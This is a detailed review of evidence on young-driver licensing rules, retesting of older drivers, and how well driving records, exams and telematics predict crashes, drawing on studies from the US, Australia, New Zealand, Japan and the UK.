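North Carolina's graduated licensing system, enacted in 1997, is one of the best-known successes. Owens and colleagues report that it reduced crashes among 16-year-olds by 38% and serious and fatal injuries by 46%. These figures come from a fact sheet by their research centre, which supported the system's introduction, so independent estimates are also useful.

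Early evaluations in other states found smaller effects. Dee and colleagues describe a 25% fall in crash rates among 16-year-olds in Michigan and a 9% fall among 15- to 17-year-olds in Florida. The Michigan researchers compared teenagers with older drivers in the same state, and the Florida researchers used neighbouring Alabama, which had not yet changed its rules, as a comparison.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 such evaluations for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health evidence, in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. All 34 reported positive results, but unsuccessful schemes may be missing because a state has less reason to publish an evaluation of rules that did nothing. The size of the reductions varied, and the reviewers could not tell which rules had the biggest effect. A meta-analysis, *Interventions to Prevent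 Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, combined five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), but rated the evidence as low quality.

National studies don't depend on which states chose to evaluate themselves. Dee and colleagues analyzed annual road deaths in 48 states from 1992 to 2002. They compared changes in states that adopted graduated licensing with changes in states that had not, and adjusted for population, unemployment, speed limits, and laws on seat belts and drink-driving. Graduated licensing was associated with 5.6% fewer deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds, but the margin of error is wide, from about 0.5% to 10%.

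They then ran the same analysis on people aged 24 to 26, whom the new rules should barely have affected. If roads had been getting safer for other reasons when states adopted graduated licensing, deaths in this group should have fallen too. The deaths did not fall, which makes the result for teenagers more believable.

Stricter laws seemed to work better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, rated each state's rules. A good rating required a learner period of at least six months and, until age 17, either a night limit starting by 10 p.m. or a limit of one teenage passenger. Dee and colleagues found 19% fewer deaths under good laws and 5.9% fewer under fair ones. The 19% is uncertain because only seven states had good laws, most of them recent. But *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, which used drivers aged 30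 to 59 as the comparison, found a similar pattern, with fatal crash rates 30% lower under good laws and 11% lower under fair ones.

Three studies described in NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) found that fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 8% to 14%. Most of the national evidence is consistent with a true reduction of around 10% for a typical law and perhaps 20% for a strict one. North Carolina's results show a much larger reduction.

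### Less driving or safer driving?

Graduated licensing could reduce crashes by making teenagers drive less, which also gives them less practice, or by making their driving safer. Crash records do not show how much teenagers drive, so researchers also need data on that to tell the two effects apart.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) got around the problem by looking at who crashes into whom, a method that Levitt and Porter had devised to study drunk drivers. In a simple version, young drivers do an amount of driving Y and adults do an amount A. All drivers are equally likely to meet one another. When two cars meet, the chance of a crash is the sum of the two drivers' risks, which are r for a young driver and 1 for an adult. The numbers of crashes are then proportional to:

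two young drivers: rY²

one young driver and one adult: (1 + r)YA

two adults: A²

Squaring the middle number and dividing by the product of the other two gives (1 + r)²/r. The amounts of driving cancel out, so the crash counts alone are enough to calculate how risky young drivers are.

The two explanations, less driving and safer driving, imply different patterns of crashes. Suppose young drivers start with three times the risk of adults. If they drive half as much but no more safely, crashes between two young drivers fall by 75% and crashes between a young driver and an adult fall by 50%. If they instead drive just as much but their risk falls to twice that of adults, these crashes fall by 33% and 25%, respectively.

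According to Moore and Morris, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found that graduated licensing reduced crashes by reducing driving, and had no effect on crashes after the restrictions ended. The main weakness of the method is that it assumes all drivers are equally likely to meet each other, when teenagers leaving the same school or party are much more likely to do so.

Gilpin (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Moore and Morris report that he found the American reductions came mainly from fewer teenagers getting licences. Passenger limits and night curfews had no effect once he accounted for the number of licences.

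That is surprising, since these limits target the most dangerous trips. Perhaps many teenagers ignore them. Moore and Morris calculate that late-night crashes with several passengers accounted for 16% of American teenage road deaths before 1996 and 13% after 2010. Nearly every state introduced both kinds of limit between those periods, so the share should have fallen much further if the limits had stopped most of these trips.

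### The night passenger limit in New South Wales

In New South Wales it did fall much further. Since July 2007, drivers under 25 on a first provisional licence have been barred from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Before the rule, crashes of this kind made up 2.8% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. Afterwards they made up 4.3% of the deaths.

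Moore and Morris linked licence records to police-reported crashes for more than 870,000 drivers. They compared the change in crashes with several passengers at night with the change during the day, when the limit did not apply:

effect = (night crashes after / night crashes before) ÷ (day crashes after / day crashes before) − 1

For example, if night crashes fell by 59% while daytime crashes fell by 5%, the estimated effect would be 0.41 / 0.95 − 1, or about −57%. Dividing by the daytime change removes the effect of anything that influenced day and night crashes equally, such as safer cars or fuel prices.

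The night-time limit on passengers reduced the targeted crashes by an estimated 57%, and hospitalisations and deaths from them by 58%. Adding drivers aged 25 to 39 as a second comparison group gave similar estimates of 55% and 53%. Crashes with several passengers also fell by 15% between 8 and 11 p.m., before the limit applied each night, probably because some evening trips would have run past 11.

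Moore and Morris found no sign that groups of friends split up into more cars to get around the passenger limit. Late-night crashes with one passenger or none did not rise significantly, and any increase was at most 17% of the reduction in the targeted crashes.

The limit prevented about 94 crashes a year per 100,000 first-year drivers, or around 1.5% of all their crashes. An evaluation that counted total crashes could easily have missed an effect that small. But the prevented crashes were unusually serious, and there were 38 fewer hospitalisations and deaths.

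The effect also outlasted the restriction, which ends when drivers move to the second provisional licence:

| Year of driving | Change in late-night crashes with several passengers |
|---|---|
| First | −59% |
| Second | −44% |
| Third | −24% |
| Fourth | −15% (not statistically significant) |

To see whether these drivers had become safer or just made fewer such trips, Moore and Morris looked at crashes for which someone else was mainly responsible. A driver's chance of being in one should depend mostly on how much they drive. These crashes fell by about as much as crashes that the young drivers caused, both in the first year and later, so less driving can explain the whole reduction.

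Moore and Morris think the drivers formed a habit. The limit had less effect on drivers who had already driven for some time without it. Their late-night crashes with several passengers fell by 40% in the first year and by a statistically insignificant 17% over the next three. The types of crash that fell most in the first year also tended to fall most later, with a correlation of 0.94.

Habit is a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. The drivers who were always subject to the limit started later than the others, so a gradual decline in late-night driving among young people could also produce a lasting difference. A few drivers also stayed on the first licence for more than a year, although most moved on within three months of becoming eligible.

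Most of the benefit came while the restriction was in force. Drivers' risk falls quickly as they gain experience, so there was less harm left to prevent in later years, and the lasting effect on serious injuries was smaller than the percentages suggest. Over the second to fourth years combined, the restriction prevented 57 crashes per 100,000 drivers but only about six hospitalisations and deaths.

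In the same month, New South Wales also increased the required hours of supervised practice from 50 to 120 and the minimum permit period from 6 to 12 months. Moore and Morris cite two studies that found no change in crashes as a result. One of them, by Kettlewell and Siminski (2020), also found that introducing the 50-hour requirement in 2000 had reduced crashes. So some compulsory practice may make new drivers safer, but the extra 70 hours seem to have added little.

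### Is the risk only postponed?

If teenagers learn mainly by driving alone, keeping them off the road at 16 may only delay their crashes. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) tested this in *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, using quarterly data for 1986 to 2007 from every American state and the District of Columbia. Graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*.

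The smaller percentage matters a lot because 18-year-olds have far more fatal crashes to begin with. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the researchers estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. By those estimates, the increase offset about four fifths of the reduction.

Dee and colleagues had found no such increase. In their data, graduated licensing was associated with 2% fewer deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds, with a margin of error from about 7% fewer to 3% more. The two results are closer than they look, because a 12% rise among 18-year-olds alone would raise deaths in the whole group by only about 4%, just outside that range. Dee and colleagues called for more research on this question because their data ended in 2002, when few teenagers had gone through the new systems and reached 18. Masten and colleagues had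 five more years of data.

Other evidence conflicts with this. The review *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* reports on a study by Kaafarani and colleagues of a 2007 graduated licensing law. Total crashes fell by 37% among 16- and 17-year-olds, 25% among 18- to 20-year-olds and 15% among people aged 25 to 29. If the 15% fall shows what would have happened without the law, crashes among 18- to 20-year-olds were still about 12% lower than expected. But the study covers only one law, which may have affected minor crashes differently from fatal ones.

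The cause of the increase that Masten and colleagues found is unknown. Teenagers who drive less at 16 and 17 may have learned less by 18. Some people may also wait until they turn 18 to avoid the rules, and then start driving alone with little practice. In Ohio, newly licensed 18-year-olds had a higher crash rate than any other age group, although other differences between the groups may have contributed.

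Waiting would also raise the crash rate of 18-year-olds for a less worrying reason. Masten and colleagues counted crashes per head of population, so having more beginners among 18-year-olds would raise the rate even if each beginner drove as safely as before. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting crashes from the day each person got a licence, instead of by age. The New South Wales study did this for the night passenger limit and found no later increase. However, the limit did not delay anyone's licence, so the study is not a good test of systems that do.

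If people are delaying getting a licence to avoid the rules, governments can apply the rules to older beginners, as Ohio has started to do. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) notes that Australian requirements typically cover everyone under 25. Few people would wait that long for a licence.

### What the restrictions cost

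Not being able to drive is a burden for teenagers and for the parents who have to drive them. In a rough comparison of this burden with the lives saved, Dee and colleagues estimated that graduated licensing would save at least 23 young lives a year in the ten states in their data that had not adopted it by the end of 2002. At $7.3 million per life, that is worth $167.9 million a year, or about $88 for each of the 1.9 million teenagers affected. They thought many teenagers might pay that much for full driving privileges.

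This calculation leaves out injuries, which are much more common than deaths. It also treats the choice as the teenager's own, although much of the danger falls on other people. In New South Wales, first-year drivers accounted for only 4% of the reduction in hospitalisations and deaths, while their passengers accounted for 46% and other road users for 50%. A teenager's willingness to pay to drive friends home at 2 a.m. is therefore a poor measure of whether the trip is worth the risk to everyone else.

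A rule's burden also depends on how much driving it prevents. Moore and Morris value the benefits of the New South Wales limit at A$738 (US$570) per first-year driver, counting prevented injuries and later effects. Trips of the kind it banned make up about 0.5% of adults' trips and only slightly more of teenagers'. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that teenagers must not value these trips highly, since they kept making fewer of them after the restriction ended. That may not follow, because people can also lose the habit of doing something they would have enjoyed.

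A narrow limit on dangerous trips seems a better trade-off than raising the licensing age or lengthening the learner period, which prevent many more trips, most of them fairly safe. But the limit only works if teenagers obey it. In New South Wales, about 1% of first-year drivers received a penalty for breaking the limit in its first year. The penalty was a fine (A$581 at the time of the study) and three demerit points, one short of suspension.

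### New rules in the United Kingdom and North Carolina

North Carolina recently loosened its system. Teenagers there have to visit the licensing office several times over at least a year and a half, and the offices have long backlogs. Owens and colleagues report that the legislature responded by shortening the learner stage, among other changes, before anyone had studied the effect on safety. The change could provide a natural experiment on how much the length of supervised practice matters.

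Northern Ireland has gone in the opposite direction, starting the United Kingdom's first graduated licensing scheme on 1 October 2026. Its Assembly approved the rules in June, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026). nidirect's official guidance, *What Graduated Driver Licensing means for learner drivers*, lists the main changes: learners must wait six months before taking the road test and complete a training programme, with a logbook that an instructor or supervising driver signs, and the restricted period after the test doubles to 24 months.

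For six months, new drivers under 24 may also carry only one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to Particle.news' *Northern Ireland Sets October 2026 Start for Graduated Driver Licensing*. The Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing FAQs* add that immediate family members do not count toward this limit.

The Northern Irish limit is close to the one in New South Wales, and people can start driving alone at 17 in both places, so the Australian results are a reasonable guide to what to expect. The Northern Irish limit lasts only six months, half as long as the Australian one. It should still cover well over half of the first-year risk, because late-night crashes with several passengers fell by 61% over drivers' first year in New South Wales even before the limit existed. It is less clear whether six months is long enough to form a habit.

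Evidence from Northern Ireland will take a while. The scheme applies to people whose provisional licence began on or after 1 October 2026, so nobody can pass under it before April 2027 except carers, who are exempt from the wait. The government is also removing a 45 mph speed limit for learners and new drivers, so if crashes on fast roads change, researchers will struggle to tell which change was responsible. They could study the passenger limit separately by comparing night and day, as Moore and Morris did.

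Great Britain has no graduated licensing scheme. A transport minister, Lilian Greenwood, said in 2025 that the government was not considering one, according to Autocar's *Northern Ireland first in UK to introduce graduated driving licences*. The government has instead proposed a minimum learning period of three or six months, with a minimum number of hours and a set syllabus. The Department for Transport's *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* reports that drivers aged 17 to 24 were involved in 24% of fatal and serious collisions in 2024. In February 2026 another minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament in a written answer that the government would respond once the consultation had ended.

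Theory Test Pro's *Minimum learning period* reports that the department supports its proposal by citing a 7% fall in fatal collision rates among 16- and 17-year-old drivers in American states that introduced a minimum learning time. The effect is plausible, but some of the fall could come from teenagers starting to drive alone later. The New South Wales results suggest that requiring some practice helps and that requiring much more may not. A learning period also doesn't limit the passengers a new driver carries at night after passing, the issue on which the Australian evidence is strongest.

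Campaigners want those restrictions too. Joy Allen, the police and crime commissioner for Durham, argued in *Graduated Driving Licences coming soon in Northern Ireland* (2026) that there is no longer any question that graduated licensing works. Her claim is fair for the youngest drivers, but less so for Britain as a whole. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, call graduated licensing the only policy shown to make young beginners safer, but note that it is used mostly in countries where people start driving young. Much of the American evidence concerns 16-year-olds, who cannot drive a car alone in Britain.

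Some of the campaigners' figures also need care. Autocar quotes a claim that new drivers are four times more likely to crash "with every same-age passenger". Taken literally, the claim means that three passengers would make a crash 64 times more likely.

According to *Young Drivers’ Commission to give young people a leading voice* (2026), an announcement from the British transport safety charity PACTS, 30 people aged 17 to 24 are examining the evidence on training, testing and licensing. The group includes learners, qualified drivers and people who do not drive. It expects to present its findings in summer 2027, which may give young people more say in future policy.

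## Do later retests and driving records predict crashes better than the entry exam?

Driving records predict crashes somewhat better than entry exams do, though still poorly. Retests of older drivers also identify higher-risk drivers, but there is little evidence that making everyone over a certain age take a road test prevents crashes. Sensors that record hard braking and sharp turns may predict crashes better than either records or retests, but so far the best-known study has tested them mainly against near misses.

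### New Zealand's road test at 80

Older drivers do not crash unusually often per person, but they tend to drive less. *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors* (Gebers, 2003) found about 5.2 crashes a year per 100 licensed drivers aged 85 and over, the same as the average for all ages and well below the 8.5 for teenagers.

From 1999 to 2006, New Zealanders had to pass a road test at 80, and every two years after that, to keep their licences. According to *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers* (Keall and Woodbury, 2014), the test took about 20 minutes. Drivers failed if they made a major error, such as not stopping when they should, or a combination of smaller ones.

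These drivers could retake the test without limit, and their risk of an injury crash in the next two years rose by 33% with each failure (95% confidence interval 14% to 55%). This estimate is adjusted for age, sex, minor traffic violations and whether the driver lived with another licensed driver.

*Prospective study of healthy older drivers* (Hoggarth, Innes and colleagues, 2013) reports that 80 of the 6,943 people who failed their first test had an injury crash, compared with 222 of the 32,357 who passed. In a group of 1,000 drivers, that means about two of the 177 who fail and about six of the 823 who pass have an injury crash.

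These counts exclude the roughly 5% of drivers who never passed and anyone who stopped driving to avoid the test, so they may understate how well the test identified risk.

Hoggarth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 56 healthy drivers aged 70 to 84 a road assessment that did not affect their licences. Over the next two years, two of the 15 who failed had a crash, as did four of the 41 who passed. The odds of a crash were therefore an estimated 42% higher for those who failed, although the paper's subtitle reports "no increase" in crashes after a failure. The confidence interval ran from 77% lower to almost nine times as high, so the study was too small to show whether the test was useless or very good.

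Even if the test identified riskier drivers, it may not have made the roads safer. Keall and Woodbury compared casualties in crashes involving drivers over 80 with those in crashes involving drivers in their seventies, who did not have to take the test. They found no improvement while the test was compulsory and no deterioration after it ended. They point out that the test kept few people off the road, and that those people probably drove less than average.

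A modest benefit, such as preventing 5% of crashes, would also have been hard to see in the trend. The 39,300 drivers in the larger study had about 150 injury crashes a year, and chance alone would typically change a number that size by about 8% from one year to the next.

The New Zealand Government's *Land Transport (Driver Licensing) Amendment Rule (No 2) 2006* (2006) removed the road test requirement for older drivers because many people considered it unfair, expensive and stressful, and because it might lead older drivers to give up driving too early. They still need a medical certificate, and doctors can send them for a road test if they have doubts. From 2008, only about 1% of licensed drivers over 80 took one.

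In 2008, New South Wales began testing drivers over 85 less often and letting them accept a limit on how far they drive instead. Transport for NSW found no change in older drivers' crash rate that it could link to the new rules.

### Renewing a licence in person

American states have more often changed whether older drivers must renew in person and whether they must take a vision test. *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (Tefft, 2014) studied these changes in 46 states from 1986 to 2011, using drivers aged 40 to 54 as a comparison group.

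Overall, changes in vision testing made no detectable difference at any age. But among people aged 85 and over, two rules seemed to reduce fatal crashes. Fatal crash rates fell by 31% when states required in-person renewal (95% confidence interval 3% to 52%), and by 36% when states required a vision test from people who did not have to renew in person (15% to 51%). Adding a vision test to in-person renewal brought no further reduction.

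That pattern suggests that the rules did not work mainly by catching poor eyesight. Tefft speculates that licensing staff or health workers notice people who seem unfit to drive. In one Missouri study, licensing staff made 27% of the referrals for medical review, most often because someone had trouble walking, seemed confused or looked frail.

The rules may also have discouraged people from renewing. After Florida began to require a vision test from people over 80 who renewed by mail or online, 93% of those who tried to renew succeeded, but 20% of those eligible did not try. Tefft counted crashes per head of population, so the rate would fall even if those who did not renew were safe drivers.

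Tefft found no benefit from road tests at renewal, but only three states had required them and the study had little power to detect a benefit. California's randomised trial of renewal by mail provides stronger evidence on vision and knowledge tests. It found no significant overall difference among drivers with clean recent records.

Hamann, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (*Injury Epidemiology*), set out to examine six renewal policies in 13 states from 2000 to 2019. They had data on 19 million drivers in crashes, but rules on vision tests, knowledge tests, road tests and reporting by doctors varied too little to analyse. So they could study only how often people had to renew and whether they had to do it in person.

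Drivers aged 65 to 74 had 8% (1% to 16%) more crashes per head in states that required them to appear in person less often than every other renewal. The difference may have little to do with older drivers, because the estimated increases were about twice as large for people aged 40 to 64, though not statistically significant. When Hamann and colleagues looked only at states that had changed their rules, the increase for 65- to 74-year-olds shrank to 2%.

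Their other main finding was that drivers aged 75 and over had 18% more crash injuries under looser rules, once the researchers allowed five years for the rules to take effect. The confidence interval runs from no increase to a 39% increase, and the estimate depends on five states. Together with Tefft's results, this is some evidence that seeing the oldest drivers in person saves lives, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of a formal test.

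### Cognitive screening in Japan

Japan has gone further than most countries in retesting older drivers. Since 2009, drivers aged 75 and over have had to take a cognitive test when they renew their licence, according to *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*. *Validation of a Cognitive Self-Assessment Tool Simulating Japan's Official Digital Test* explains that the test checks whether they know the date and time and can remember things with the help of cues. Since 2017, anyone whose result suggests dementia has had to see a doctor, and they lose their licence if the diagnosis is confirmed. Since 2022, drivers aged 75 and over have also had to take a road test if they committed certain violations in the past three years.

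*Cerebral gray matter volume identifies healthy older drivers with a critical decline* cites a government report which found that over half of the older drivers in accidents had normal cognitive function. This figure alone does not show whether the screening identifies risky drivers, because that also depends on how many older drivers in general have normal results. If, for example, 20% of older drivers had impaired cognition and accounted for 40% of accidents, 60% of accidents would still involve drivers with normal cognition. But the impaired drivers' risk would be about 2.7 times that of the others, a much stronger link than any entry exam has shown.

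Screening also does harm when it makes people stop driving who would not have crashed. If New Zealand had taken the licence of everyone who failed their first test, it would have stopped about 87 people from driving for each one who had an injury crash in the next two years. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* describes a review that linked giving up driving to depressive symptoms and worse general health. Part of that link probably exists because people in failing health are more likely to stop driving. But studies that adjust for health still find a link with depression, and losing the ability to visit friends or go shopping harms even people who stay well.

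### Convictions and past crashes

Once people have driven for a few years, licensing authorities can check their driving records instead of retesting them. California gives drivers points for traffic convictions and for crashes they were responsible for, and can suspend the licences of those who collect too many.

Gebers and Peck (2000), in *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers*, tried to predict crashes from three years of these records, along with age, sex, type of licence, medical conditions and some facts about the driver's neighbourhood. They built an equation using data on 76,194 drivers and tested it on 76,737 others. Its predictions correlated at 0.16 with the number of crashes in the following three years.

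The researchers then flagged the drivers with the highest predicted risk, choosing the cut-off so that they flagged about as many people as actually crashed. For every 1,000 drivers, the results were:

| | Crash within three years | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 103 | 133 |
| Not flagged | 103 | 764 | 867 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

Flagged drivers were 1.9 times as likely to crash as the others, but the equation flagged only 23% of the drivers who crashed. It classified 79% of all drivers correctly, while predicting no crashes at all would have been right for 87%. A more complicated method, which predicted crashes and citations together, identified 26% of the drivers who crashed. Kwong, Kuan and Peck's equation from the 1970s had a higher correlation (0.271), so a better equation may be possible.

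Simple counts of past incidents also carry some information, as Gebers's 2003 inventory shows:

| Record over three years | Relative risk of crashes in the next three years | Drivers with no crash in the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| One crash | 1.51 | 82% |
| Two crashes | 2.11 | 77% |
| Three or more crashes | 3.26 | 66% |
| One citation | 1.41 | 84% |
| Three citations | 1.97 | 79% |
| Six or more citations | 2.44 | 75% |

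The comparison groups are drivers with no crashes and drivers with no citations. Drivers with three or more crashes had a high relative risk, 3.26, but there were only 333 of them among about 185,000 drivers, and two thirds of them had no crashes in the next three years.

*Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk* (Gebers, 1999) compared 17 models on about 140,000 drivers and found the same limit. The 1,000 drivers whom the best models ranked as riskiest had 603 crashes over four years, compared with 453 for the 1,000 with the most points. The models identified high-risk drivers better than points did, but those 603 crashes were only about 2% of the total.

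A driver's total past crashes predicted later crashes better than just the ones they were responsible for, partly because there are more of them. Another reason is probably exposure, since someone who drives all day will be hit by other people more often. Holders of commercial licences, who mostly drive long distances for work, also had more crashes in Gebers and Peck's equation. An authority deciding whether to suspend a licence should care whether the driver is careless or just drives a lot, though an insurer may not.

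Penalties can also make a record look less informative than it is. Drivers with one conviction for a serious offence, such as drunk or reckless driving, later had only 11% more crashes than drivers with none. Gebers suggests that jail and licence suspensions reduce the risk these drivers pose.

### Hard braking and sharp turns

Researchers at Virginia Tech use hard braking and other sudden manoeuvres to stand in for crashes, which are rare even in very large sets of driving data.

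In *Do elevated gravitational force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes* (2012), Simons-Morton and colleagues put sensors and cameras in the cars of 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. They counted how often each teenager started, stopped or turned sharply per mile driven. This rate correlated at 0.60 with the rate of crashes and near crashes, far higher than any correlation in the California records.

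*Elevated G-Force Event Rate Analyses* (Simons-Morton, 2012) tested whether one month's driving predicted a crash or near crash in the next. The model had an area under the curve of 0.76, meaning that 76% of the time it would give a case that ended in a crash or near crash a higher risk score than one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The model still scored 0.74 on data the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

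The main problem is that the model mostly predicted near crashes, of which the teenagers had 238, compared with 36 crashes. A driver usually avoids a crash at the last moment by braking or swerving hard, so the predictor and the outcome partly measure the same thing. The model also took account of crashes and near crashes in the previous two months, so its accuracy does not come only from sharp braking and turning. The crashes must have included many minor bumps, since Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that 26 of the 42 teenagers had at least one impact.

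The result probably overstates how well the model would predict ordinary crashes. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 new drivers crash in their first year, and that a model with an area under the curve of 0.74 flags the riskiest 200. If the scores of drivers who crash and drivers who don't follow bell curves of equal width, the model would flag about 57 of the 120, roughly twice as many as an exam with a relative risk of 1.25. The correlation would be about 0.25. Because crashes depend partly on luck, even a perfect measure of risk could not do much better than that at Ohio's crash rate. A count of sharp stops and turns is very unlikely to come that close to perfection, so the true number is probably well below 57.

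Where people drive could also affect the results. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) studies hard braking as an indicator of dangerous stretches of road rather than dangerous drivers. If a badly designed junction makes everyone brake hard, a careful driver who passes through it every day will look worse than a careless one who doesn't.

### How the predictors compare

The table puts the main results on one scale. The fourth column shows how many of the drivers who crashed would have been in a random sample of the same size.

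| Reason for flagging a driver | Flagged per 1,000 drivers | Flagged drivers who crash | Expected by chance | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an entry exam with a relative risk of 1.25 (one year) | 200 | 29 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Fails first road test over 80, New Zealand (injury crashes, two years) | 177 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| One or more past crashes, California (three years) | 135 | 25 | 18 | 1.5 |
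| Two or more past citations, California (three years) | 125 | 26 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Gebers and Peck's equation, California (three years) | 133 | 30 | 18 | 1.9 |

The first row is the imaginary exam from earlier, which is about as predictive as Queensland's hazard perception test and more predictive than a single failed road test in Ohio. The few drivers in New South Wales who failed an entry road test at least four times had a relative risk of 1.79. That is similar to the risk for drivers with two citations, but far fewer people fail four times than get two citations.

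This comparison unfairly favors driving records in some ways. The California figures cover three years, which gives risky drivers more time to crash, and they are not adjusted for mileage, whereas the Queensland researchers adjusted for exposure. The California drivers were also 46 years old on average, and a given number of citations may mean something different for an 18-year-old.

After allowing for luck, the flag still predicts crashes better than the imaginary exam, but by a smaller margin. Gebers and Peck cite an estimate that even a perfect set of predictors could have a correlation of only 0.37 with crashes over three years. Their flag had a correlation of 0.11, about 30% of that maximum. The imaginary exam's correlation is about 13% of its own maximum over one year. A fairer comparison would use the same new drivers and test whether their exam results or their first-year citations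 better predict their second-year crashes.

### The evidence arrives late

Unlike a driving record, an entry exam has the advantage of giving a result before anyone drives alone. New drivers face their greatest risk in the first few months, when their records are still empty. Even over three years, two thirds of the California drivers had no citations.

Waiting for drivers to crash before intervening is especially harmful. In Gebers's data, about 24,900 drivers crashed at least once in the first three years, with at least 28,000 crashes between them. Over the next three years, they had about 2,100 more crashes than the same number of drivers with clean records would have had. So even a programme that reduced their risk to that of drivers with clean records would prevent only one crash for roughly every 14 that had already happened.

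Citations can warn of risk before anyone gets hurt, because police can stop a driver just for speeding. Sharp braking and turning can reveal risk even sooner. The teenagers in Virginia averaged almost eight such events per 100 miles, so a few weeks of driving would produce more data on each of them than years of official records.

That would be early enough to help new drivers during their most dangerous period, if the events predict ordinary crashes and someone acts on them. The teenagers did not seem to correct themselves after a crash or near crash. Simons-Morton found no significant change in how sharply they drove in the following days, week or month, although a study of 42 people could easily have missed a small change.

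## Why does greater driving skill not reliably mean fewer crashes?

More skill makes any given trip safer, but drivers choose which trips to make, how fast to go and how much attention to pay. They can use extra skill to drive faster instead of more safely. Exams also test little of the kind of driving in which new drivers crash. Trials of driver training have mostly found no lasting reduction in crashes, although few could have ruled out a modest benefit.

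### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Researchers distinguish driving skill from driving style. Skill is the limit of what a driver can do, such as how accurately they can judge a gap or steer through a bend. Style is how they choose to drive, including their speed, their distance from the car in front and whether they use a phone. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010), in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, point out that many behaviours linked to collisions are part of driving style, while many skills are not reliably linked to collisions.

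Personnel psychologists make a similar distinction about work. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli distinguished maximum performance (what people can do when watched and trying) from typical performance (what they usually do). They found that the two were only weakly related among supermarket cashiers. A test measures something close to maximum performance if people know someone is assessing them, accept that they should do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly.

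A road test meets all of these conditions. Someone who usually speeds can keep to the limit during the test and has good reason to. The examiner may judge the candidate's skill fairly well but will learn little about their usual driving style. Driving with a parent is probably closer to typical performance, though it still differs from driving friends home at night.

Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991) describes ordinary driving as "self-paced" because drivers decide how difficult to make it. If that is why skill does not reliably prevent crashes, skill should matter more for people who cannot set their own pace, such as bus drivers with a fixed route and timetable. The chapter cites a study of bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki whose results on performance tests correlated strongly with their crash rates. In Calgary, bus drivers who processed information better in laboratory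 tests also had fewer crashes. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

These results fit the explanation, but they could have another cause. Bus drivers have fairly similar exposure, and the Helsinki study covered 26 years. Both facts make any link between skill and crashes easier to detect, even if drivers' freedom to set their own pace doesn't matter.

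Comparisons between age groups also suggest that quick reactions and good eyesight are not enough to prevent crashes. Young drivers generally do better on both than older drivers, but according to the chapter, 20-year-olds have about six times as many severe crashes per mile as 40-year-olds. Experience must account for some of that gap. *An Evaluation of Waiving the Driving Tests for Selected Graduates* (Harrington, 1970) found that male students in California did better than female students on every test except the one on attitudes, yet had worse accident records, though the men may also have driven more.

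### Racing drivers on ordinary roads

In the early 1970s, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered a "Master Driver's License", which would have given special privileges to drivers who proved they were highly skilled. Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, checked whether such drivers were safer. They compared the ordinary driving records of people in Florida, New York and Texas who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America with those of other drivers of the same age and sex.

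In every state, the racing drivers had more crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations per driver. They reported driving more miles, but further analysis suggested that mileage did not explain the whole difference.

The study is good evidence that very skilled drivers are not necessarily safe. It is much weaker evidence that skill makes people dangerous, because racing may attract people who already like to drive fast. According to the chapter on driver behaviour, the racing drivers might have crashed even more without their training. The drivers also reported their own mileage. In a later essay, Seminar's *Education and driver training*, Williams criticised the "naïve assumption" that skill guarantees safety, and his study supports that criticism. To measure the effect of skill itself, researchers need to train some ordinary drivers and compare them with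 others.

### Skid training and confidence

The Nordic countries taught beginners to drive on slippery roads on a large scale. In Norway, the second phase of driver training included one course on slippery roads and another on driving in the dark. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that the slippery-road course raised accident risk for a couple of years, while the course on driving in the dark lowered it. Both effects appeared only among men, which makes them somewhat less convincing. Similar courses in the basic phase of training had no effect.

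Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to study a Norwegian slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three suggested an increase in accidents, but only one of the results was statistically significant.

The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) describes a meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues of six studies of courses in emergency skills, such as recovering from a skid or swerving around an obstacle. Crash rates rose after every type of course, by 12% for car drivers and by 45% for ambulance drivers. The federation gives no margins of error, so these figures could be far from the true effects, especially the one for ambulance drivers.

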